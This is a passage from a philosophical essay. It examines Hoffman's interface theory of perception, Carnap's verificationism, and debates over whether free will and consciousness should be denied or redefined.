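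The theorem shows less than its name suggests, because the Fitness-only animal uses everything it knows about the world, while the Truth animal throws away all but its best guess. A punter who weighs the odds on every horse will likewise do better than one who bets as if the favourite were certain to win, but this doesn't show that knowledge of horses is a handicap. Prakash and colleagues say that they modelled both animals as making inferences about the world only so that the two could compete on equal terms, and that they don't think real perception works that way. In Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman and his co-authors answer the complaint that their accurate perceivers are straw men by saying that their simulations covered every possible definition of accurate perception. That may be a good defence of the simulations, but not of the theorem.

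The probability also depends on treating all payoff functions as equally likely, however jagged. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), Prakash, Fields and colleagues use a similar count to argue that payoffs almost never preserve the structure of the world. If the eleven salt levels all had different payoffs, there would be 39,916,800 ways to rank them, and only two would follow the amount of salt, upwards or downwards. But a little more salt usually makes only a small difference to the eggs. Prakash, Fields and colleagues reply that anyone who prefers another way of counting has to justify it, and they believe nobody can. They add that payoffs close to the true order are also close to countless false ones. Chemistry seems to me to justify treating smooth payoffs as more likely, though Hoffman could say that chemistry describes only the interface.

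### Consciousness without tables

Conscious realism is Hoffman's name for his account of what lies behind the interface. *Hoffman’s Conscious Realism* (Allan, 2022) summarises it as the view that objects don't exist independently of our perceiving them and that only conscious agents really exist. The Popular Mechanics article *You’re an ‘Avatar in a VR Game,’ Scientist Claims* (Dimitropoulos, 2026) introduces Hoffman's ideas with a multiplayer driving game in virtual reality, which has real players but no real car.

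Unlike Frankish, who rejects the feel of experience but not the existence of physical objects, Hoffman accepts experience and denies that brains and postboxes exist unperceived. If Hoffman is right, neurons are icons too, so brains can't produce consciousness.

The theorem doesn't support this part of his view, since it doesn't specify what the world behind the interface consists of. The evolutionary argument even seems to threaten it. We have no more reason to expect natural selection to make introspection accurate than to make eyesight accurate, and Graziano and Frankish describe introspection as giving us a useful but false picture of our own states. Hoffman could appeal to direct acquaintance, as Chalmers does, to explain why introspection is exempt. But then his confidence in consciousness would rest on acquaintance, not on evolution.

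### Using evolution against the world it describes

Many critics object that Hoffman's argument undermines itself, because biologists learned about natural selection from fossils, finches and genes, which are part of the external world he calls into question. Bagwell raises this objection in *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking* against anyone who uses evolution to debunk belief in ordinary objects, and in *Debunking interface theory* (2023) against Hoffman in particular.

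Hoffman and his co-authors answer in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* that evolution has an abstract core of variation, selection and retention. This core, known as Universal Darwinism, doesn't require DNA or organisms, and people have speculated that it also applies to art, music and languages. So Hoffman can keep the algorithm without relying on organisms such as finches. Bagwell thinks this answer leads to a fatal dilemma. One difficulty with the answer is that, although the algorithm may describe any world that contains things that vary and get copied, we need evidence that our senses came about in this way, and that evidence comes from organisms such as finches.

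In *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories*, his reply to Bagwell, Hoffman argues that the mathematics of a theory can overturn the concepts it began with. This does happen in science. Einstein started with clocks and ended by giving up the ordinary idea of simultaneity. But he could still explain what clocks measure, and Hoffman leaves us nothing comparable to trust.

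Hoffman could make the argument more safely by assuming the ordinary picture, on which our senses evolved in a world of objects, only to show that it implies its own unreliability. This would be consistent, but it would show only that something in the ordinary picture is wrong, not that conscious agents are all there is. It would also need a better proof that evolved senses are inaccurate.

### Animals with more than one goal

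Berke and colleagues also consider feeding, and suppose that the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. Say that feeding is worth 20 at the lowest salt level and 2 less at each level above it. The payoff frog's colours don't help it choose where to feed, because red and green pools are both worth 10 on average. The quantity frog averages 13. If frogs feed once for every time they lay eggs, the payoff frog still wins, by 23.9 to 23.7. If they feed twice, the quantity frog wins by 36.7 to 33.9.

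This matters only if the colours the frog sees stay the same when its goals change. If pools looked a different colour whenever it got hungry, it could have a separate interface for each goal. Berke and colleagues point out that human vision doesn't seem to work like that. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal whatever our goals are. Some psychologists dispute that perception is generally this rigid, so Berke and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on that rigidity.

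They simulated populations of 1,000 perceivers with two colours and eleven quantities, for 1,500 generations. With one goal, the most common perceiver at the end had colours that followed the order of the quantities in only 8% of runs. This rose to 12% with five goals, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. But their standard of accuracy is low, because a perceiver meets it even if it can only tell the smaller quantities from the larger ones.

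Dalla Riva (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *Between Interface and Truth*. If an animal uses one fixed set of percepts for many tasks, selection favours distinguishing any two states of the world that matter differently to its tasks, as far as its capacity allows. A frog that can't tell level 3 from level 9 has to treat them alike, so it does worse whenever a goal makes one worth more than the other. It loses nothing by confusing states that never make a difference to its tasks. With a single task, the same mathematics gives Hoffman's result. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023) also find that partly accurate perception wins once environments change.

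Dalla Riva recalls an objection by the vision scientist Barton Anderson that doesn't depend on an animal having thousands of goals. An animal that has to keep its own salt level steady must know whether that level is too high or too low. The payoff frog in a red pool knows that the water is bad, but not whether to look for fresher or saltier water.

In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) listed all 15 ways of grouping four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the task is to name the first digit, a perceiver that groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 is always right. Another that recognises 01 and 11 exactly but confuses 00 with 10 has more information, yet it can be right only 75% of the time. But when one perceiver made every distinction that another made and some extra ones, its best possible score was higher in 90 of 135 comparisons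 and equal in the other 45. So a perceiver with less information can do better if it has kept the right distinctions, or if extra detail takes a lot of resources, but having less information never improves the score by itself.

In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh considered whether having many goals would favour accurate perception. They saw no principled reason why it should, but left the question to future models. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem covers changing payoffs, because Fitness-only does at least as well at every moment. This doesn't answer Berke and colleagues, since the theorem gives both animals the same senses and so can't show which senses would evolve.

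Hoffman could better reply that the newer models show that an animal's percepts will differ where the world differs in ways that matter to it, but not that the percepts resemble the world. Every file on a desktop can have a different icon without the icons resembling the files, and red doesn't resemble salt. I think this is correct, but someone could accept it and still believe in pools, since it only warns us not to assume that pools are in themselves the way they look. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), which is about bees and bats, defends the stronger view that vision needs accurate internal models of the world.

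### Carnap's two geographers

Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted philosophy to be as clear as science. In *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928) he imagines two geographers who go to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. One is a realist about the external world and the other an idealist. They agree on whether there is a mountain, and on its position, shape and height. They disagree only when the realist adds that the mountain is real independently of anyone's perceptions, and the idealist answers that only the perceptions are real.

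Carnap held that a statement has factual content only if we can at least conceive of experiences that would support it or its opposite. His two geographers, a realist and an idealist, can't conceive of any such experience for their philosophical statements about the external world. He concluded that neither statement has content, so neither is true or false.

Carnap's view is closer to calling realism incoherent than to calling the world an illusion. It is true that there are no witches. But if "The mountain is independently real" has no content, its denial has none either, so Hoffman's claim that objects don't exist unperceived looks as empty as the realism he attacks. The comparison with round squares isn't exact either, because "There are round squares" is false, while Carnap thought realism was neither true nor false.

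Carnap kept everything that the geographers agreed on. Whether a mountain is real or only a legend, a mirage or a dream is a legitimate empirical question, and geographers know how to answer it. Physicists and historians could go on as before.

Carnap treated the dispute about whether other people's minds are real the same way. His criterion would also seem to rule out claims about zombies, since no observation could distinguish a zombie from a conscious person. It is harder to use against someone's belief that she is in pain. She will say that the pain itself is an experience that supports her belief, and a criterion that relies on experience can't easily disqualify it.

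### Why philosophers gave up the criterion

The Vienna Circle and its allies spent two decades trying to state the criterion properly. If a statement has content only when observations could prove it, then "All copper conducts electricity" has no content, because nobody can test every piece of copper there will ever be. So they tried weaker versions of the criterion.

In 1936 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed that a statement is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply alone. But any statement can pass this test. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and "If the Absolute is lazy, this kettle will boil" together imply that the kettle will boil. The second statement doesn't imply this alone, so the first counts as meaningful even though it is nonsense. Ayer tightened the rule, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed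 that almost any statement could still pass.

W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that the mistake was to look for the content of each sentence separately. When astronomers found that Uranus was off course, they could have given up Newton's laws, but they supposed there was another planet and found Neptune. The observation counted against their whole set of beliefs, and they had to choose which one to change. As part of a larger theory, realism about the external world might likewise help explain what we see, without predicting anything by itself.

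The criterion also seems to fail its own test, since it is hard to conceive of an experience that would support it. Carnap could call it a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", but then a metaphysician is free to reject the proposal.

Carnap loosened the criterion in the 1930s, and in 1950 he put the point differently. He argued that once we have adopted the language of physical things, we can ask whether there is a piece of paper on the desk and find out by looking. But whether to adopt that language is a practical decision, which he thought we should judge by how well the language serves us.

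Even without the criterion, Carnap's example of the two geographers shows that they can't settle their disagreement by studying the mountain further. But concluding that they have no disagreement requires the criterion or something like it. Other doubts about the external world do have consequences we can check. For example, radical solipsism gives no good explanation of why Schwitzgebel kept losing at chess.

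## Whether to say "it does not exist" or "it is not what we thought"

Carnap's two geographers agreed about everything they could observe and still disagreed about whether the mountain was real. A compatibilist and a denier of free will can be in the same position, and so can a physicalist and an illusionist who agree about what happens in the brain of someone with toothache. When people learn that they were wrong about something, as they did with whales and witches, the facts may not settle whether they should say that it doesn't exist or that they misunderstood it.

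### What happened to vital force

Many biologists once thought that living things contained a vital force, or élan vital, that dead matter lacked. Later biologists explained growth, healing and reproduction by chemistry. In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik describes three possible responses. We could reduce vital force to the properties that make things alive. We could eliminate it as an imprecise idea. Or we could find traces of it everywhere, since even atoms respond to what happens around them. Tomasik thinks we would be making the same claim about the world in each case. He thinks we could likewise identify consciousness with certain algorithms, drop the concept, or attribute consciousness to every computation.

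Biologists gave up the term "vital force" but kept "life", even though many people had thought that the force was what made things alive. "Vital force" was easy to drop because "life" covered everything people wanted to keep.

Dennett treated words about the mind in a similar way. He advised philosophers to respond to talk of qualia by asking "What qualia?" But he defended a revised idea of free will, and Tomasik quotes him as saying of consciousness in 2017, "I'm just saying it isn't what you think it is." Treating the words differently seems reasonable to me, because few people outside philosophy would miss the word "qualia", whereas doctors need to say whether a patient is conscious and judges need to say whether someone signed a contract freely.

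Carlsmith (2021), in *Grokking illusionism*, separates two disputes that often get mixed up. The first is about whether the world contains anything non-physical. The second is between physicalists who say that consciousness exists and physicalists who say that it doesn't. These physicalists disagree only about whether a purely physical world counts as having consciousness in it, which Carlsmith says often starts to look like "a matter of terminology". Similarly, in the free will debate, libertarians disagree with everyone else about what happens when people choose, while compatibilists and people who deny free will can agree about that.

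One of Carlsmith's readers wasn't persuaded by the comparison with vital force. He said he could accept that life is complicated machinery before anyone had explained the machinery, because machines and living bodies are both material things. But however closely he looked, a computation and the blueness of the sky still seemed to him to be different kinds of thing. People who think this disagree with illusionists about some of the facts, not just about which word to use.

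### Two ways a word can get its reference

On one view, a word refers to whatever fits the description that people associate with it, and to nothing if nothing fits. On another view, people attach a word to some examples, and later speakers use it for whatever is of the same kind, even if most of their beliefs about that kind are wrong.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated the second view with cats. Suppose we discovered that all cats have always been robots controlled by Martians. If being an animal is part of the description that fixes what "cat" refers to, we would have to say that there are no cats. Putnam thought we should say instead that cats have turned out to be robots.

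Heller (1996), in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats*, applied this idea to free will. A compatibilist might say that people act freely when they do what they want and nobody threatens them. Critics reply with counterexamples, such as Pereboom's case of a murderer whose brain is controlled from moment to moment by neuroscientists. Heller points out that a compatibilist could accept that the counterexample shows something about our concept of free action and still be right about what free actions are. Similarly, water is H2O, even though Shakespeare didn't have H2O in mind when he wrote about water.

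Shaun Nichols thinks that "free will" can refer either by a description or by examples. He assumes that ordinary people wrongly believe that their choices are undetermined, and asks whether it follows that there is no free will. People once had false beliefs about both whales and witches, but concluded only that witches do not exist. According to *Free will eliminativism* (Caruso 2015), Nichols relies on experiments suggesting that people refer in different ways in different kinds of sentence. Someone who says "Free will does not exist" is probably relying on the description, while someone who says "Free will isn't what we thought" is probably relying on examples, and both statements are true. So Galen Strawson, who says free will is impossible, and the philosopher Manuel Vargas, who says we have misunderstood it, could both be right.

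Gregg Caruso grants Nichols's assumptions for the sake of argument but thinks that free will doesn't exist whichever way the word refers. People could name whales by pointing at one, but nobody can point at free will, so Caruso thinks that people probably named it after the experience of acting freely. He imagines people who respond to reasons as well as we do but who feel about everything they do the way a lorry driver might feel on reaching his destination with no memory of the road. Such people would probably never have thought of free will. Caruso also thinks that the experience of acting freely presents our choices as undetermined. If our choices are determined, the name never referred to anything real.

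McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, replies that Caruso is again relying on a description to fix what "free will" refers to. If examples fix what a term refers to, it shouldn't matter what the people who introduced the term believed about those examples. McCormick adds that even if the first attempt to name free will failed, people could later have attached the term to some similar ability that we do have.

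The example of heat supports McCormick. People presumably picked out heat by an often misleading sensation, but the word refers to the motion of molecules that usually causes that sensation. If people picked out free will by a feeling in the same way, the term should refer to whatever usually causes the feeling. On Yudkowsky's account, the cause is a brain comparing the options it can reach, and this process certainly exists.

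### Choosing a meaning on moral grounds

Nichols thinks that our practical interests can decide which way of referring we adopt. Kelly McCormick objects that letting people with different interests use a word differently can be dangerous. Suppose Anne, a sixteenth-century village healer, is on trial as a witch. Her friend says that there are no witches, meaning that nobody has a pact with Satan. A scholar who collects old remedies says that there are witches and Anne is one, meaning that she has the traditional knowledge he is looking for. On Nichols's view, both could be speaking the truth, but what the scholar says could get Anne burned. McCormick concludes that everyone in the village should use the friend's meaning, because saving innocent people from being burned matters more than finding new medicines.

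McCormick thinks the same kind of reasoning favours saying that we have free will. She considers Vlad, a dictator who has ordered air strikes on hospitals and encouraged his soldiers to commit rape. At his trial, Yulia, who lost her only child and was one of the soldiers' victims, says that he did it freely and is to blame. His lawyers answer that he didn't choose his genes or the brutal regime that raised him. McCormick grants that free will deniers have a serious concern, that punishment may harm people who don't deserve it. But she thinks that defending victims matters more, and that siding with the lawyers would be a further insult to Yulia.

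The court clearly shouldn't let Vlad go. But, as with McVeigh, it can condemn him and lock him up without deciding whether he had ultimate control over his character. Caruso and Pereboom, who both deny free will, think the state may detain dangerous people for roughly the same reasons it may quarantine the sick. If the court also wants Vlad to suffer for the sake of suffering, it has to ask whether he deserves it, and choosing a meaning for "free will" can't settle that.

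In an earlier paper, *Why we should(n’t) be discretionists about free will*, McCormick also doubted that Nichols could consistently hold both that the two sides speak truly and that this makes their disagreement less serious. Vargas argues in *Contested terms and philosophical debates* that Nichols's view faces serious difficulties. I think one is that people who know about both meanings still have to decide which to use with each other, and that is often what they were arguing about.

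### Vargas's revision and Deery's natural kind

Vargas (2005), in *The Revisionist's Guide to Responsibility*, separates what people think about free will from what they should think about it. He believes that ordinary thinking includes the idea that determinism would rule out free will, and he recommends that we give up that idea and keep free will. He calls this approach revisionism and defends a moderate form of it. Most compatibilists want to show that their account fits what people already mean, but Vargas doesn't need to, so experiments such as Nichols and Knobe's, in which most students saw determinism as a threat to responsibility, are no problem for him. He asks why people's intuitions should be a good guide to the truth about free will, and why we can't change the concept if it serves us badly.

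One objection to Vargas's approach is that it could "save" any concept. Someone could claim that witches exist by revising the concept to mean women who own black cats. Whether a revision is reasonable depends on whether people can still use the revised concept for what they wanted from the old one. Villagers who fear curses can't use the new concept of a witch that way. We can still use a concept of free will that drops undetermined choices to decide whom to hold to a promise, whom to excuse because of a threat and when a teenager is old enough to sign a lease. We can't use it to decide who deserves eternal torment, so whether Vargas has revised free will or replaced it depends on how much that matters to us.

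Oisín Deery thinks free actions may form a real grouping in nature, as orangutans do. Orangutans tend to share many features because they have common ancestors, but no single feature determines whether an animal is an orangutan. In *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, Deery argues that people choose freely when they exercise a similar cluster of capacities, related in the right ways to each other and to the world. If this is correct, most of us choose freely most of the time, whether or not determinism is true and whatever we believe about it.

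The main objection to such a view comes from Putnam's Martians. If they had secretly controlled everything anyone ever did, then by the reasoning about cats we should say that free actions had turned out to be under Martian control. Most people would instead say that nobody had ever been free. Deery claims that his account avoids this objection, and it might, because a person whose every move depends on a Martian's wishes arguably doesn't have capacities related to the world in the right way. But people would deny that Martian-controlled actions were free before hearing any theory about clusters. That suggests that what "free" refers to depends on at least some description, and not only on examples.

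### Dennett and Harris

The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris had an argument with Dennett that shows how small the difference between denying and revising can be. According to *Free Will and “Free Will”* (Harris 2012), the two agree that the libertarian idea of free will makes no sense, that randomness wouldn't make us any freer and that determinism doesn't make effort pointless. If Harris ever speaks Mandarin, for example, it will be because he took classes and hired a tutor, even if earlier causes led him to do so. Yet Harris calls free will an illusion and says that Dennett, who holds that we have the only kind worth wanting, "has simply changed the subject".

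Harris thinks Dennett treats free will like colour. Colours aren't out in the world in the way they seem to be, but nobody is wrong to talk about blue skies. Harris instead compares free will to our impression of seeing everything in front of us at once, clearly and without interruption. In fact we see sharply only in a small central area, our eyes keep jumping from point to point, and each eye has a blind spot. We can notice some of this if we pay close attention, and Harris believes close attention exposes the illusion of free will too.

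He admits we could redefine "continuous" so that our vision counted as continuous. But if drivers kept running people over because they overrated their eyesight, a new definition wouldn't help. He thinks belief in free will does similar harm by making people feel justified in hating criminals and wanting revenge on them.

This is a good reason to tell people about their mistake, but not necessarily a reason to deny that there is free will. A road safety campaign could tell drivers that they see less than they think without telling them that they can't see. Harris also accepts most of what Dennett wants to keep. He agrees that voluntary acts differ from involuntary ones and adults from children, and that punishment can be useful. People who hear that free will is an illusion may think that these distinctions are illusions too, while people who hear that it is real may think that criminals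 deserve to suffer. The first mistake is like the one that many of Nahmias and Murray's participants made about determinism. Anyone who wants to avoid both mistakes has to say which kind of free will she means, and once she has, it hardly matters whether she says that free will exists.

### An undecided word

Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, argue that many disputes about consciousness are like this. A posteriori physicalists think that conscious states are physical states, and that we can only discover this by investigation, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Illusionists agree that everything is physical, but think that no physical state could meet the requirements for being conscious. So the two groups agree about what exists but disagree about whether any of it is conscious.

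Brown and Papineau compare caloric with stars. Caloric was a fluid that scientists thought flowed from hot things to cold ones. When physicists learned that there was no such fluid, they concluded that caloric did not exist. Astronomers once thought that the stars sat in great spheres that carried them around the Earth. When they learned that there were no such spheres, they still said that stars existed. Brown and Papineau think that nothing had settled whether being a fluid was part of the meaning of "caloric", or whether sitting in a sphere was part of the meaning of "star". Physicists could have said that caloric had turned out to be a kind of motion, and astronomers could have said that there are no stars, only distant sources of light.

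They explain why words are so often undecided in this way. Some description has to go with a word or it won't refer to anything in particular. If I hold up a shoe and say "that", you can't tell whether I mean this shoe, shoes in general or the leather. But if everything we believed about a thing were part of the meaning of its name, the name would refer to nothing, because we are always wrong about something. Between these extremes, people can leave open which beliefs are part of a word's meaning. Physicists don't need to decide whether having a nucleus is part of what "atom" means, because all atoms have nuclei.

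Similarly, when nearly everyone was sure that the mind wasn't physical, nobody needed to decide whether being non-physical was part of what "conscious" means. Once many philosophers came to think that everything is physical, they had to decide, and past usage didn't determine the answer. Brown and Papineau conclude that illusionists and a posteriori physicalists should stop looking for an argument that would settle their dispute.

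An illusionist might reply that people feel strongly that consciousness isn't physical, so this must be part of the concept. Brown and Papineau answer that people once felt just as strongly that the stars circle the Earth. Unlike Anthis, who thinks "conscious" is too vague to settle whether bees or programs are conscious, they don't think their argument casts doubt on whether cats are. They say only that it is undecided whether the word requires something no physical state could have, and that question is the same for cats as for people.

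Their argument about how the word got into this position seems right, but I doubt that the two sides agree on everything else. Balog, a physicalist, and Graziano disagree about how introspection works. She thinks a thought about the smell of lavender contains the smell, whereas he thinks we consult a simplified model. Neuroscientists could in principle find evidence for either account. If Balog's is true, "illusion" would be a strange word for what happens when we notice a smell.

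### What the choice of word leaves unsolved

Chalmers thinks most forms of illusionism don't address the hard problem. If weak illusionists are right that consciousness only seems non-physical, we still don't know why there is something it is like to have a brain like ours. Chalmers says the same about the other features they reject, because the hard problem arises as long as there is something it is like to be us. So to get rid of the problem, an illusionist has to deny this, as strong illusionists do.

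Chalmers also considers defining consciousness as whatever makes us say that we are conscious. Something does make us say this, so consciousness in this sense certainly exists, and explaining it would be an ordinary scientific task. He counts this as strong illusionism under another name, because it keeps the word "consciousness" but not what he thinks we ordinarily mean by experience.

Chalmers admits that the choice between the different illusionist views is "in a way" verbal. Illusionists can all agree that brains represent themselves as having simple, basic qualities that they don't have, and differ only about what to call "phenomenal consciousness". But he thinks the term should be used for whatever our introspective concepts are supposed to pick out. According to illusionists, those are the simple qualities, so on his view they should say that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist.

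Brown and Papineau would answer that our concepts only incline us to believe in such qualities, and that this inclination doesn't make the qualities part of the concepts' meaning. But Chalmers's main point would survive, since a physicalist doesn't explain anything just by keeping the word "conscious". Brown and Papineau accept that some real questions remain, such as whether a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room would learn a new fact about the world when she first saw red, and whether a perfect physical copy of a person would have to be like the original in every way. People can ask both questions without using the word "conscious".

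### Desert and the badness of pain

Brown and Papineau make the same argument about free will. They suppose that the people who first used the term believed free decisions were both uncoerced and outside the laws of physics. If no decision is outside those laws, they think it is up to us whether to say that there is no free will or that free decisions are just uncoerced ones. They think the real issue is whether we should blame and punish people if physical laws govern everything they do.

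We can treat the choice between "it does not exist" and "it is not what we thought" as a question about a word if we can describe free will without mentioning responsibility. But if free will is the control that would make people responsible, asking whether we have it is partly asking whether anyone deserves blame, which is not a question about a word. Pereboom and his compatibilist critics can agree on all the facts about a murderer's brain and still disagree about whether it is right to make him suffer.

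For consciousness, the closest thing to desert is the idea, which Pautz defends, that pain is bad in its own right. Both ideas seem to need the more demanding concept. If people have only the compatibilist's kind of control, it is harder to see why suffering that does no good could be fair. And if pain is only a state we are disposed to avoid, it is harder to see why it is bad apart from our wanting to avoid it.

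Harris wants people to stop believing that criminals deserve to suffer, and thinks the world would be better if they did. But Frankish and Tomasik don't want anyone to care less about pain. Tomasik says we should combine eliminativism with more intuitive ways of thinking about consciousness, so that our moral conclusions don't go wrong. He thinks that in principle we could do ethics without the idea of consciousness, because we could judge how badly off people are from their brain activity and their own reports. We might even find processes that "suffer" without being able to tell anyone. A realist will ask why any of these processes should matter if nothing hurts. Tomasik answers that we project value onto the world, so we can go on caring about such processes without a further fact to justify it.

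An illusionist and a physicalist will usually agree about the facts and about what to do for someone with toothache, so their remaining dispute is mostly verbal. A compatibilist and a denier of free will, by contrast, may agree about the facts and still disagree about what to do with a criminal. For people who don't accept that everything is physical, however, the dispute about consciousness is more than verbal. A dualist thinks that whether there is something it is like to have toothache is itself one of the facts, so she can't give it up by choosing a different word.

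### Keep the belief, revise the word or drop it

Saul Smilansky would leave people with their false belief in libertarian free will. In *Free Will, Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality Of Illusion* (2012), he argues that compatibilists and their opponents are both partly right, because some kinds of blame and desert require libertarian free will, which he thinks nobody has, and others don't. He predicts that the results would be "dire and destructive" if most people stopped believing in it, so he considers the illusion morally necessary. Publishing this view is awkward, because any reader it convinces loses the illusion. His prediction is the opposite of Harris's, and we can't tell which of them is right about a whole society from the survey evidence about what people believe or from Blackmore's report that she lives well without the belief.

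Vargas instead proposes keeping the term "free will" and changing what people mean by it. Courts and parents could then go on talking as they do, but people may also go on believing what they always did. Biologists could teach schoolchildren what life is, but philosophers have no comparable way to teach the public a new meaning of "free will", and most judges will never hear of his proposal. Changing a word's meaning seems to work best where experts already control how people use the word.

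Scientists could also drop the word. Elizabeth Irvine recommends this for "consciousness" because different ways of measuring it give conflicting results. Tomasik similarly suggests that instead of saying a person was conscious of a flash of light, we could say that information about the flash was "globally available", meaning that it reached the brain systems that control speech, memory and action. Instead of asking whether insects feel pain, he would describe what their nervous systems do when something injures them. Scientists have no comparable reason to drop "free will", because neuroscientists already study more specific things, such as how people inhibit a movement or choose between rewards.

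Even if we stop using the word "consciousness", we still need to explain why people found it puzzling. Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, accepts this, although she doesn't think there is a genuine hard problem. She suspects that some people don't find consciousness puzzling at all, while others notice a puzzle but give it little weight. If so, that is a problem for theories that trace the puzzlement to the basic workings of perception and introspection, which nearly everyone shares. Irvine thinks that differences in styles of thinking, values or academic commitments are more likely causes. She adds that these can be very hard to change in an adult, so a scientist might stop using the word in her papers and still find consciousness mysterious for the rest of her life.
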